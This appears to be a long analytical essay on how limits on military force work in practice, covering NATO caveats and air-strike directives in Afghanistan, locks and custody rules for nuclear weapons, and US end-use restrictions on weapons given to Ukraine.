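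President Jacques Chirac kept France's regular troops in and around Kabul, where there was little fighting, while a small special forces unit fought in the south. After Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded him in 2007, France sent a battalion to the more dangerous province of Kapisa. In both countries, a new leader changed what the army was allowed to do much faster than its abilities could have changed.

Saideman and Auerswald developed their account of personal experience from the same interviews they used to illustrate it, so these cases do not test it independently. Their evidence against other explanations, such as public opinion, is stronger. Average public support for the mission was 21 percent in Poland and 35 percent in Britain, which both had loose rules, and 38 percent in Germany, which had tight ones. But *Losing on the Home Front*, a study of 26,776 survey respondents in nine ISAF countries,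 found that soldiers' deaths increased demand for withdrawal. A government could therefore have imposed caveats to avoid losing support, and average support figures would not show this.

### What the caveats cost

NATO generals put the number of known restrictions at 50 to 80. The harm they did is clearest in particular operations. After a mass prison break in the summer of 2008, a French training team needed permission from Paris to accompany its Afghan battalion, and both arrived about 24 hours late. Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation. German trainers stayed behind when their Afghan battalions left the north, so those battalions went into combat without the people who arranged their artillery and air support.

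Caveats also restricted information sharing. Germany's parliament had barred the country's ISAF troops from the separate American-led counter-terrorism mission. Germany therefore could not give its reconnaissance photographs to allies who might use them for that mission, although the largest members of ISAF, the United States and Britain, took part in both missions.

Most of this testimony comes from officers of countries with looser rules, who had reason to complain. German officials replied that NATO had never asked them to rescue an ally and that their minister could have approved such a request. Officers from allied countries disputed this. Germany also had few armoured helicopters, and lifting a caveat would not have fixed that shortage.

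General John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that caveats increased the risk to every member of the force. Saideman and Auerswald suggested that the restrictions might decide whether NATO succeeded, but their own troop figures make this hard to believe. The 16 contingents had about 80,750 troops, 80 percent of them from the six countries with loose rules. About 16,000 troops were under tight or medium caveats, roughly half as many as the United States sent as reinforcements in 2009 and 2010. Lifting those caveats would have eased the burden on the other troops, but the war was going badly in the south and east, where American, British and Canadian troops were already fighting with few national restrictions.

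If a country would otherwise have sent no troops, counting missed operations also overstates the harm done by caveats, the national restrictions on how troops could be used. The Dutch government collapsed in 2010 in a dispute over extending its mission in Afghanistan. Where a party in a governing coalition would have vetoed an unrestricted deployment, caveats made it possible to send troops.

### The directive of July 2009

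By 2009 air strikes had become a political problem. The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, attributed 828 civilian deaths in 2008 to Afghan and international forces, 552 of them from air attacks. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), US Central Command concluded that the strikes had been lawful but recommended tactics that prioritised avoiding civilian casualties.

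General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF in June and signed a new tactical directive on 2 July. The released text is in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. McChrystal allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, which remain secret. He also forbade his troops to enter or fire on mosques except in self-defence, and left searches of homes to Afghan forces wherever possible. Commanders could still use otherwise restricted force if nothing else would effectively protect their soldiers' lives. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the aim as restricting close air support (strikes near friendly troops) to cases where those troops were in imminent danger of being overrun.

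These limits went beyond the law of war, which allows attacks on military targets unless the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. McChrystal thought a lawful strike could still help the Taliban by turning Afghans against ISAF. The change was smaller for some contingents. In AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), Royal Air Force commanders said the directive brought ISAF into line with procedures Britain had long followed.

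Civilian deaths from air attacks fell sharply. UNAMA's *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010) reports 359 deaths in 2009, 35 percent fewer than in 2008. The total fell another 52 percent in 2010, to 171. UNAMA (2011) also noted a significant increase in the use of aircraft that year, so a decline in flying cannot explain the second fall.

Other changes may explain part of the decline. McChrystal's predecessor had already issued a milder directive in 2008, and half of 2009 had passed before the new one took effect. McChrystal also commanded both ISAF and the separate American force, which simplified the chain of command. More American infantry arrived, and a larger force can surround a house and wait in situations where a small patrol might need an airstrike. UNAMA credited the new command, the clearer structure and the directive together. The directive probably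 caused much of the decline, because it addressed the kind of strike that had killed so many people, but the yearly totals don't show how much.

The exception for self-defence was a weak point because it relied on honest reports of an emergency. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called in American jets against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The pilots were reluctant, and the colonel's side falsely told them that German troops were in contact with the enemy. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. Germany had relaxed its ban on offensive action a few months earlier, and Saideman and Auerswald think the scandal over the bombing probably reversed that change in practice.

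### Did restraint endanger soldiers?

McChrystal acknowledged in the directive that restraint carried risks for his troops, but he expected greater risks from an alienated population. However, different soldiers bear these risks. A platoon under fire from a house is in immediate danger, while sparing the house benefits whoever patrols the district in the following months.

The best-known complaint concerns the village of Ganjgal, where the Taliban ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers on 8 September 2009. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that officers at a command post cited the new rules when they refused repeated requests for artillery. Five Americans died. A military investigation blamed poor leadership at the command post. The self-defence exception seems to cover this case, so the officers probably applied a stricter rule than the one McChrystal wrote.

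General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010, judged the directive generally sound but found that some lower commanders had added their own restrictions. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reports that, according to American officials, some troops had avoided calling for air power even when it was appropriate. Each level of command had a reason to be more cautious than the directive required, because it would take the blame for a dead civilian. The directive that Petraeus issued on 1 August kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but no longer let commanders add restrictions. Civilian deaths from air operations stayed low after this change, and UNAMA counted 126 in 2012.

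Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a retired officer, defended the policy in a 2016 article that the ICRC reprints. They wrote that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell 41 percent between 2010 and 2012, while American losses in ground combat fell 22 percent. These figures show that both can fall together, but not that restraint made soldiers safer, because McChrystal's directive was already in force in 2010 and American troops began to withdraw in 2011.

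A comparison that begins in 2009 looks worse, because American deaths rose from about 310 that year to about 500 in 2010. But the number of American troops also rose, from about 68,000 at the end of 2009 to about 100,000, and many moved into Taliban strongholds. Roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths, and close air support does little against them. The soldiers' objection is convincing for particular firefights, but the totals don't show whether it holds for the force as a whole.

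### Do civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

If McChrystal was right, insurgents attack more often after foreign troops harm civilians. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They used records of about 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and compared Afghan districts where violence had previously followed similar trends. PRI (2013) reports their early estimate that each incident of civilian harm led to six more clashes on average. A revision in October 2010 reduced the estimate to one. They found no similar effect in Iraq.

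The difference between the two estimates matters for the soldiers' argument. If the directive prevented 100 incidents of civilian harm in a year, it would have prevented 100 clashes on the revised estimate, or 600 on the earlier one. The UN counted an average of 960 security incidents a month in 2009, or about 11,500 in the year, so the directive would have reduced violence by roughly 1 or 5 percent. This calculation is rough because the UN and the military counted incidents differently, but it suggests that any gain in soldiers' safety was modest. Matching districts by past trends also cannot fully rule out that ISAF harmed more civilians where fighting was about to increase anyway.

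Revenge is one possible reason for the extra attacks. Another is that civilians stop helping the side that hurt them. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found in declassified military records that Afghans harmed by insurgents responded by giving information to the security forces. If harm by ISAF likewise turns civilians against it, a bombed village would tell ISAF less about roadside bombs. This is an inference, because the study measured only the response to harm by insurgents.

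### The loosening of 2017

ISAF's mission ended in 2014, and a smaller American-led force stayed to advise the Afghan army. The force's aircraft could generally strike Taliban fighters only when those fighters were close to Afghan or American troops. In 2017 President Donald Trump's administration dropped this requirement. Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, told Congress that October that the administration had lifted rules that "did not allow us to employ the air power fully", as quoted in Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose*.

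In a 2020 paper for the Costs of War Project at Brown University, Neta Crawford, a political scientist at Boston University, used UN counts to show that international air strikes killed about 330 percent more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. She attributed the increase to the looser rules and to heavier bombing intended to pressure the Taliban in negotiations. The American military called her report "one-sided", according to SOFREP's *Army Rebuffs “One-Sided” Report on Afghan Civilian Deaths*.

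The US Air Force's published totals of bombs and missiles released over Afghanistan help separate the number of strikes from the harm each one did.

| Year | Civilians killed by international air strikes | Weapons released (approximate) | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 127 | 1,300 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | 154 | 4,400 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 393 | 7,400 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 546 | 7,400 | 7.4 |

Between 2016 and 2019, the number of weapons used grew more than fivefold, while deaths per weapon fell slightly. On this comparison, heavier bombing explains the whole increase in deaths. But deaths per weapon doubled between 2017 and 2019, so heavier bombing explains only part of the increase over that period. The 2016 rate is also unreliable, because one battle near Kunduz that November accounted for about a quarter of the year's deaths.

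The number of strikes is partly a result of the rules. Once crews no longer had to wait until the Taliban were near friendly troops, they had far more targets. They could also bomb drug laboratories in the desert, which may have lowered the rate of deaths in 2017. Strikes also increased because the number of American troops rose from about 8,400 to about 14,000 in 2017, and more advisers joined Afghan units in the field, where they could request strikes. The rules did not change between 2018 and 2019 as they had in 2017, yet deaths rose by 39 percent although the number of weapons used stayed the same. The looser rules made the heavier campaign possible, and the decision to bomb more heavily and the choice of targets then determined how many civilians died.

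Afghan air operations caused a smaller share of the deaths. SOFREP gives Crawford's figure for 2019 as 700 deaths from air strikes by all pro-government forces. Subtracting the 546 deaths from international strikes leaves 154 for Afghan and unidentified aircraft. The proportions changed after February 2020, when the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban and sharply reduced its own strikes. Crawford found that the Afghan air force killed 86 civilians in the first half of 2020 and 70 in the next three months, an increase from about 14 a month to 23. The United States had trained and equipped that air force, but the new American restraint did not apply to Afghan pilots.

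## How is a limit built into a nuclear weapon?

The limits in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan depended on people obeying orders and reporting honestly. At Kunduz, one false report was enough to get round McChrystal's directive. American officials did not want control of nuclear weapons to depend on obedience alone, and in the 1960s they began to build some of the limits into the hardware.

### Always and never

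A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, because an enemy who doubts this may attack. It also wants them never to go off without such an order, whether through accident, madness or disobedience. As War on the Rocks explains, the American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two demands conflict. Suppose that a launch needs one officer to turn a key, that one officer in a thousand would do so without orders, and that an officer is alive and at his post 95 percent of the time when a real order comes. If the launch instead needs two officers to each turn a key, only one pair in a million would both do so without orders, but both would be in place for a real order only about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The one-in-a-million figure is too low,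 because one officer might persuade or threaten the other.

Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* (1992), a history of American nuclear custody, treated the dilemma as a problem of civilian control. Under what he called assertive control, civilians keep the weapons or the codes away from the officers who would use them, which favours "never". Under delegative control, they hand over the weapons and trust the officers' professionalism, which favours "always". Feaver rejected the older idea that politicians can set the aims of a war and leave operations to the military. With nuclear weapons, an operational detail such as who keeps a code may determine whether a war starts.

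### Custody and the two-person rule

At first the United States kept the bombs away from its armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of the bombs at the start of 1947. In 1948 President Harry Truman refused a military request for custody. The fissile core of an early bomb was a separate part, so the commission could keep the cores even where the air force had the casings.

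This arrangement weakened during the Korean War. In April 1951 Truman gave the Air Force nine complete bombs for possible use in the Far East. Most of the arsenal passed to the armed forces over the next decade, because a surprise attack might not leave time to fetch the cores. Newer weapons also had their cores sealed inside, which made separate storage impossible.

Once the armed forces had complete weapons, they relied heavily on the two-person rule. Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, says the rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. He adds that missile crews broke the rule all along by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force ignored it.

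### Two keys for Thor

Dual-key control applies the same idea to two governments. In February 1958 the United States agreed to station Thor missiles in Britain, and 60 were in place by April 1960. British crews operated the missiles, but the McMahon Act required the warheads to stay under American control, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the British and American officers at each missile site received their orders through separate chains of command. The British officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could stop a launch by withholding its order. The responsible minister promised Parliament that the decision to launch would be joint (Hansard, 1959).

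The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles. Preparing a Thor for launch would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The argument for a faster launch prevailed in May 1960, and the warheads went onto the missiles. From then on, the second key was almost the only American control. A paper for the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, pointed out the legal difficulty. If one key gave the Americans exclusive custody of a warhead, the British could claim exclusive custody too, because they had the other.

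The keys were also less secure than they looked. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. Twigge and Scott think British crews may have been able to arm their missiles without American consent. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have done so without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch. The two governments had equal vetoes on paper, but the British veto was stronger because the British had more people at the site.

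### American bombs on allied aircraft

Elsewhere in NATO, the Americans had even less control. By 1960 allied fighter-bombers were standing on runways with American nuclear bombs attached and allied pilots in the cockpits. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found one of these aircraft guarded by a single young American with a carbine. They asked him what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

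The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to a commentary on declassified documents that OpEdNews reposted. Officials also worried that front-line commanders might fire nuclear weapons on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force was about to overrun them.

President John F. Kennedy shared these doubts and wondered whether American control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies until there were plans to fit them with locks.

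### The permissive action link

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered links for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He gave the order in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the options a week earlier in a memo attached to the order.

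Wiesner listed four aims that a link might serve, in order of difficulty:

- to stop a single deranged person
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without authorisation. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, which would also need a way to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

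Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes. Fitting links only to the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and to the bombs on allied alert aircraft would have cost $2.9 million. The programme he approved also covered American forces, including weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and cost about $23 million. Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964. The hardware ranged from electromechanical locks on longer-range missiles to simple combination locks on some bombs. Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire.

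In general terms, the link interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm, and the right code completes it. Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not easily wire around it. Later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries, because a short code is otherwise easy to find by trial. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and someone who tried one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If the weapon shut itself down after five wrong entries, that person would have one chance in 2,000 of finding the code. With a six-digit code, the chance would be one in 200,000.

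The lock stops only people who do not have the code, so the strength of the limit depends on who holds the code as well as on the device. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian next to the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. Feaver distinguishes the message that unlocks a weapon from the message that authorises its use. The right code will open the lock even if the order that came with it is false. The lock also does not protect anyone from a reckless president, who, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out, is the only person able to order the use of American nuclear weapons. Separate safety devices protect against fire, lightning and crashes.

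Officers feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. The equipment might keep a weapon from working even after it was unlocked, or the code might not reach the crew in time. Wiesner said that the equipment was too simple to cause the first problem, and he was probably right. But delivering the code depended on headquarters and radio links that the Soviet Union could attack. He answered that an order to fire needed a working channel anyway, and that the code could travel over the same one. This is convincing for a crew that would always wait for orders, but it does not help a commander who has authority to act when communications have failed.

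The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because they let commanders disperse weapons in a crisis and still keep control of them. Weapons kept in a few storage sites are easy to destroy, but spreading them among forward units makes them easy to lose. The locks helped meet both halves of the requirement, since more weapons would survive an attack and fewer people could misuse them.

Installation took much longer than Wiesner expected, even though a memorandum of March 1963 gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the summary in The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no links during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy sent instructions that the American commander there should destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without presidential permission. In 1974,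 when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no links. Installation took another two years to complete.

### Authority to fire without the president

A president can release a code only if he is alive and able to communicate. According to Blair (2014), secret American studies found that a small number of Soviet nuclear weapons could kill US political and military leaders and cut the channels for launch orders. After such an attack, a strict rule that only the president could authorise nuclear use would have stopped the United States from retaliating.

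President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this problem by giving certain commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, a practice called advance authorisation or predelegation. Burr (2001) traces its development in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation, which officials turned into detailed instructions over the next three years. The recipients included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles.

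The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on large American forces abroad. A commander could act only if there was no time or no way to reach the president, and his authority ended as soon as communication became possible again. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and he could not reach the president in time, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

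Eisenhower knew the risk and repeatedly tightened the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions, each certifying that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak and feared that allies would respond by restricting American weapons on their soil. The policy stayed secret until the early 1980s, and the text came out only in 2001, with parts still withheld. The documents suggest Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the instructions in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

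Advance authorisation lets a commander carry out more operations under stated conditions, but the commander judges whether those conditions have arisen. It therefore has the same weakness as the self-defence exception in Afghanistan, with far worse consequences if the commander is mistaken. If the weapons have code locks, the commander must also have the codes to use this authority. Once he has them, the locks no longer restrain him, and only his instructions prevent him from acting before the conditions arise.

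### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Defense Department postponed a decision on locks for them until it had a feasibility study. The missiles did get a control that required an eight-digit code before launch. Blair (2004) claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Air Force had set this code to 00000000 so that nothing would delay a launch. By Blair's account, Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, was shocked to hear this more than thirty years later.

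Asked by the House Armed Services Committee about the claim that the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros, the Air Force replied that such a code had never been used to enable the missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair responded in 2015 by quoting Air Force manuals. The 1973 manual told crews that the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros, and its launch checklist instructed them to turn the enable switch, with no step for entering a different code. The 1978 checklist had a step for entering an unlock code.

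According to an official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair also quotes, the command made the change because it had decided to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. To make this safe, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and arranged for the code to arrive with the launch order. This is strong evidence for the main part of Blair's claim. Whatever the digits were, the crews had the code beside them until 1977, so it gave no protection against them. Blair adds that the command wanted fewer crews to save money. If so, the Air Force introduced a real lock because of a plan to cut costs.

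Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, objects in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that a permissive action link is part of the warhead, whereas the Minuteman code controlled the launcher. He also argues that the links were meant for weapons that allies held or enemies might capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is right about the devices, but his account of the links' purpose is too narrow. Wiesner's aims included preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces". Kennedy applied this aim in Europe but not to the silos at home, where capture was less likely and a fast launch mattered more.

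### Why Britain relied on procedure

In 1962 British bombers had no code locks. Twigge and Scott write that the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, had practical control of Britain's nuclear force and had been given authority to attack the Soviet Union in some circumstances. Cross recalled that during the Cuban crisis he repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry and got no answer. One of his senior officers remembered constant contact, so it is uncertain how isolated Cross was.

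Britain later moved its main nuclear force to submarines but still fitted no locks. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, pressed for a firm physical control, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest that its senior officers might disobey orders. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports a BBC finding that a submarine commander could in theory fire without a code from the prime minister. The defence ministry defended its safeguards, which are largely procedural. They include a two-man rule, which according to SIPRI requires both the prime minister and a senior deputy to take part in sending the order.

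Like British submarines, American ones went for decades without permissive action links. They relied on procedures that involved most of the crew. AFP says that the United States, Russia and France, unlike Britain, require a code to arm their weapons, but for submarines the difference between Britain and the United States was much smaller during those decades. Both navies had similar reasons for going without the links. An enemy is unlikely to capture a submerged submarine, no foreign troops have custody of its weapons, and a code may not reach it after an attack. A lock would therefore have done little more to prevent unauthorised use and could have seriously weakened the submarine's ability to fire when ordered. The main remaining danger is a group of officers acting together, and Britain has relied on its crews' discipline to prevent that.

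### Conditions for a lock

The American locks in Europe were affordable partly because relatively few weapons needed them. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons there, according to Unredacted (2015), so Kennedy's programme cost roughly $10,000 a weapon or less. That added little to the price of a nuclear bomb, but it would have been far too much to spend on each of the millions of ordinary shells and bombs that an army uses.

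A nuclear detonation is a single act, and the weapon has to be armed first, so designers had one place to put the lock. Nobody fires nuclear weapons in daily work, so the lock did not slow down any routine task. AI safeguards, by contrast, have to separate forbidden uses of a model from the permitted uses that occur all day.

Finally, the owner has to want the lock enough to pay for it and accept the delay. The United States could fit locks before it handed weapons to allies, as it later modified rocket launchers for Ukraine. It accepted the expense and delay in Europe because it did not fully trust the people who might get hold of the weapons. The Air Force and the Royal Navy trusted their own crews and feared a failure to fire more than unauthorised use.

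## What can a supplier forbid its customer to do?

A supplier that hands over a weapon without a lock relies on end-use restrictions and on the recipient's need for further help. The United States, the world's largest arms supplier, has written its basic restrictions into law.

### The conditions in American law

Section 4 of the Arms Export Control Act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, allows American sales and leases of weapons to foreign governments only for certain purposes. These are mainly internal security, legitimate self-defence, action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and collective measures that the United Nations requests or that fit its Charter. The Foreign Assistance Act has a similar list of permitted purposes for military aid, in the U.S. Code section *Utilization of defense articles and defense services*.

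Under section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, a buyer must agree to guard the weapons about as well as the United States would. It must also get the president's consent before using them for a purpose other than the agreed one or transferring them to anyone outside its government. The president may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the weapons to the new owner. The president must notify Congress of the most valuable transfers, and Congress then has 15 days to block a transfer to a NATO member or another close ally, and 30 days to block any other.

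An agreement with a particular country can permit a narrower range of purposes than the act does. A country that fires at an invading army's bases is defending itself, so the general list would probably have allowed Ukraine to do this, and the United States needed a narrower condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (2012), neither act defines "legitimate self-defence", so the president and Congress decide what it covers. When Israel used American aircraft to bomb the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis in 1985, Ronald Reagan's administration called the raid "understandable as an expression of self-defense".

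A country that commits a "substantial violation", judged by the quantities involved or the gravity of the consequences, can lose its American credits. If it used the weapons for a forbidden purpose, it can also lose cash sales and deliveries of weapons already ordered. These penalties require a formal determination by the president or Congress that the violation occurred. Even then, the president can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that a halt would seriously damage American security. Congress can prevent this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Between 1976, when Congress overhauled the law, and March 2012, neither the president nor Congress made such a determination, according to the Congressional Research Service.

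US presidents preferred to suspend deliveries, which they could do without finding that the buyer had broken its promise. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, Reagan held back 16 fighter aircraft until August. The United States imposed sanctions that lasted for years after Turkey used American weapons in Cyprus in 1974 and after Israel used cluster bombs in Lebanon in 1982.

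Enforcement is weak. According to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's investigators at GAO, the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations in February 2025. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had checked most of the other incidents against the reporting rules. While investigations were open into 12 incidents that the auditors examined closely, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the countries concerned.

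The 158 incidents include lost equipment and badly secured stores, so not all of them involved misuse. But inspectors are much better at finding such problems than at finding misuse. They check serial numbers and the seals on missile containers, which shows whether a missile is still in its store but not what the owner fired it at. GAO had already found in 2022 that this monitoring was not designed to detect use for a forbidden purpose. News reports and social media brought 12 of the incidents to light.

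A simple comparison shows when the threat of losing supplies should work. Suppose a forbidden strike is worth *g* to the recipient and the supplier detects it with probability *d*. The supplier then cuts off supplies with probability *s*, and those supplies are worth *D* to the recipient. If nothing else matters, the recipient has reason to obey when

*g* < *d* × *s* × *D*

A government that lends a few trucks to a militia is unlikely to detect misuse (*d*) or punish it (*s*). Ukraine could not secretly fire an American missile into Russia, because Russia would find the wreckage and publicise it. Ukraine also risked losing American supplies that were worth a great deal to it. It was uncertain whether Washington would punish a violation, because cutting supplies would weaken a country that it wanted to help.

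### The altered launchers, 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine received its first HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers made in the United States. Ukraine had promised not to use American weapons on Russian territory, but it could strike targets in Crimea and the other regions that Russia had occupied and claimed.

In December the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had altered every HIMARS launcher before sending it to Ukraine, so that it could not fire the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS). HIMARS can normally fire this ballistic missile, whose longest-range versions reach 300 kilometres. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* explains that the rockets Ukraine had received reached about 70 kilometres.

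The United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS, so the alteration blocked something Ukraine could not yet do. But eight other countries, including Poland, Romania and Turkey, owned the missiles. American law already forbade them to pass any on without consent, and the alteration guarded against one of them doing so anyway. Officials also worried that Ukraine might stop keeping its promise about Russian territory.

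The Pentagon refused to discuss how it configured the launchers, and the story depends on unnamed officials. The War Zone suggested simplified software as one possible way to alter them. A physical block would have been harder to build, because ATACMS and the rockets come in containers with the same outer dimensions. Ukraine received shorter-range ATACMS in the autumn of 2023 and soon fired them at Russian airfields in occupied territory. If the alteration was real, the United States must have reversed it or supplied other launchers.

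The promise covered only American weapons. On the day of the Journal's report, Russia accused Ukraine of hitting two air bases hundreds of miles inside Russia with converted Soviet reconnaissance drones. Ukraine was also looking for weapons that would not depend on the United States.

### Firing across the border, 2024

On 10 May 2024, Russian troops crossed the border north of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. They could assemble on the Russian side without fear of American rockets because the United States did not allow Ukraine to fire them into Russia. Guns on the Manchurian bank of the Yalu had been similarly safe from American bombers during the Korean War. At the end of May, President Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons over the border at forces that were attacking Kharkiv or preparing to do so. The permission excluded ATACMS missiles, although the United States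 had already supplied the longer-range versions.

In August the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that argued for lifting the remaining limits, counted about 245 known Russian military and paramilitary sites within range of ATACMS. The United States let Ukraine attack only about 20 of them, and only with shorter-range rockets. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, replied that Russia had already moved the aircraft that dropped glide bombs on Ukraine out of the missiles' range.

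Austin's reply dealt with only part of the list. More than 200 of the sites were not air bases, and an army cannot move a large depot or a repair works as easily as an aircraft. The Russian withdrawal also helped Ukraine, because bombers based farther away take longer on each flight and can fly less often. The possibility that Biden would change the rule may have helped prompt the withdrawal before Ukraine had fired any missiles.

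The institute's count is nevertheless a poor measure of how much the limit hindered Ukraine. Ukraine had few ATACMS, and every missile fired into Russia was one fewer for Crimea, where the rules already allowed attacks. If Ukraine had, hypothetically, 50 missiles and needed three for each target, it could attack 16 targets whether it was allowed to hit 20 sites or 245. The longer list would only have let it choose better targets. The limit also helped Russia, which had to defend or empty only the sites that Ukraine was allowed to hit. Permission to hit all of them would have spread Russia's air defences more thinly.

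In November 2024, two months before he left office, Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles into Russia. TRT World's *Biden approves Ukraine's use of US long-range missiles to strike Russia* links the decision to Russia's deployment of North Korean troops, and adds that some American officials doubted it would change the course of the war. Robertson (2024), in *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle*, called it the latest White House reversal on which weapons to send and how freely Ukraine could use them. On 19 November Ukraine reportedly fired its first ATACMS into Russia, at an arsenal in the western town of Karachev.

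### The Pentagon's review, 2025

Before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he had said that he disagreed "very vehemently" with Biden's decision, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. His administration did not announce a new ban, but Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, designed a review procedure under which only the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, could approve a strike inside Russia. *Pentagon has been blocking Ukraine from long-range strikes on Russia for months* (Hlushchenko, 2025), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the procedure had prevented ATACMS strikes inside Russia since late spring, and that Ukraine had asked for at least one and been refused.

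A review of this kind can have the same effect as a ban without the political damage of announcing one. That August, while the Pentagon was approving nothing, Trump wrote that Ukraine had no chance of winning if it could only defend, and he criticised Biden for not letting it fight back.

The procedure also covered Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain had developed with France and given to Ukraine. A cruise missile flies low along a planned route, so planners need the target's exact position, the shape of the ground on the way and, ideally, the location of air defences. American officials said that Storm Shadow strikes relied on American targeting data. They did not explain which data Britain and Ukraine could not replace.

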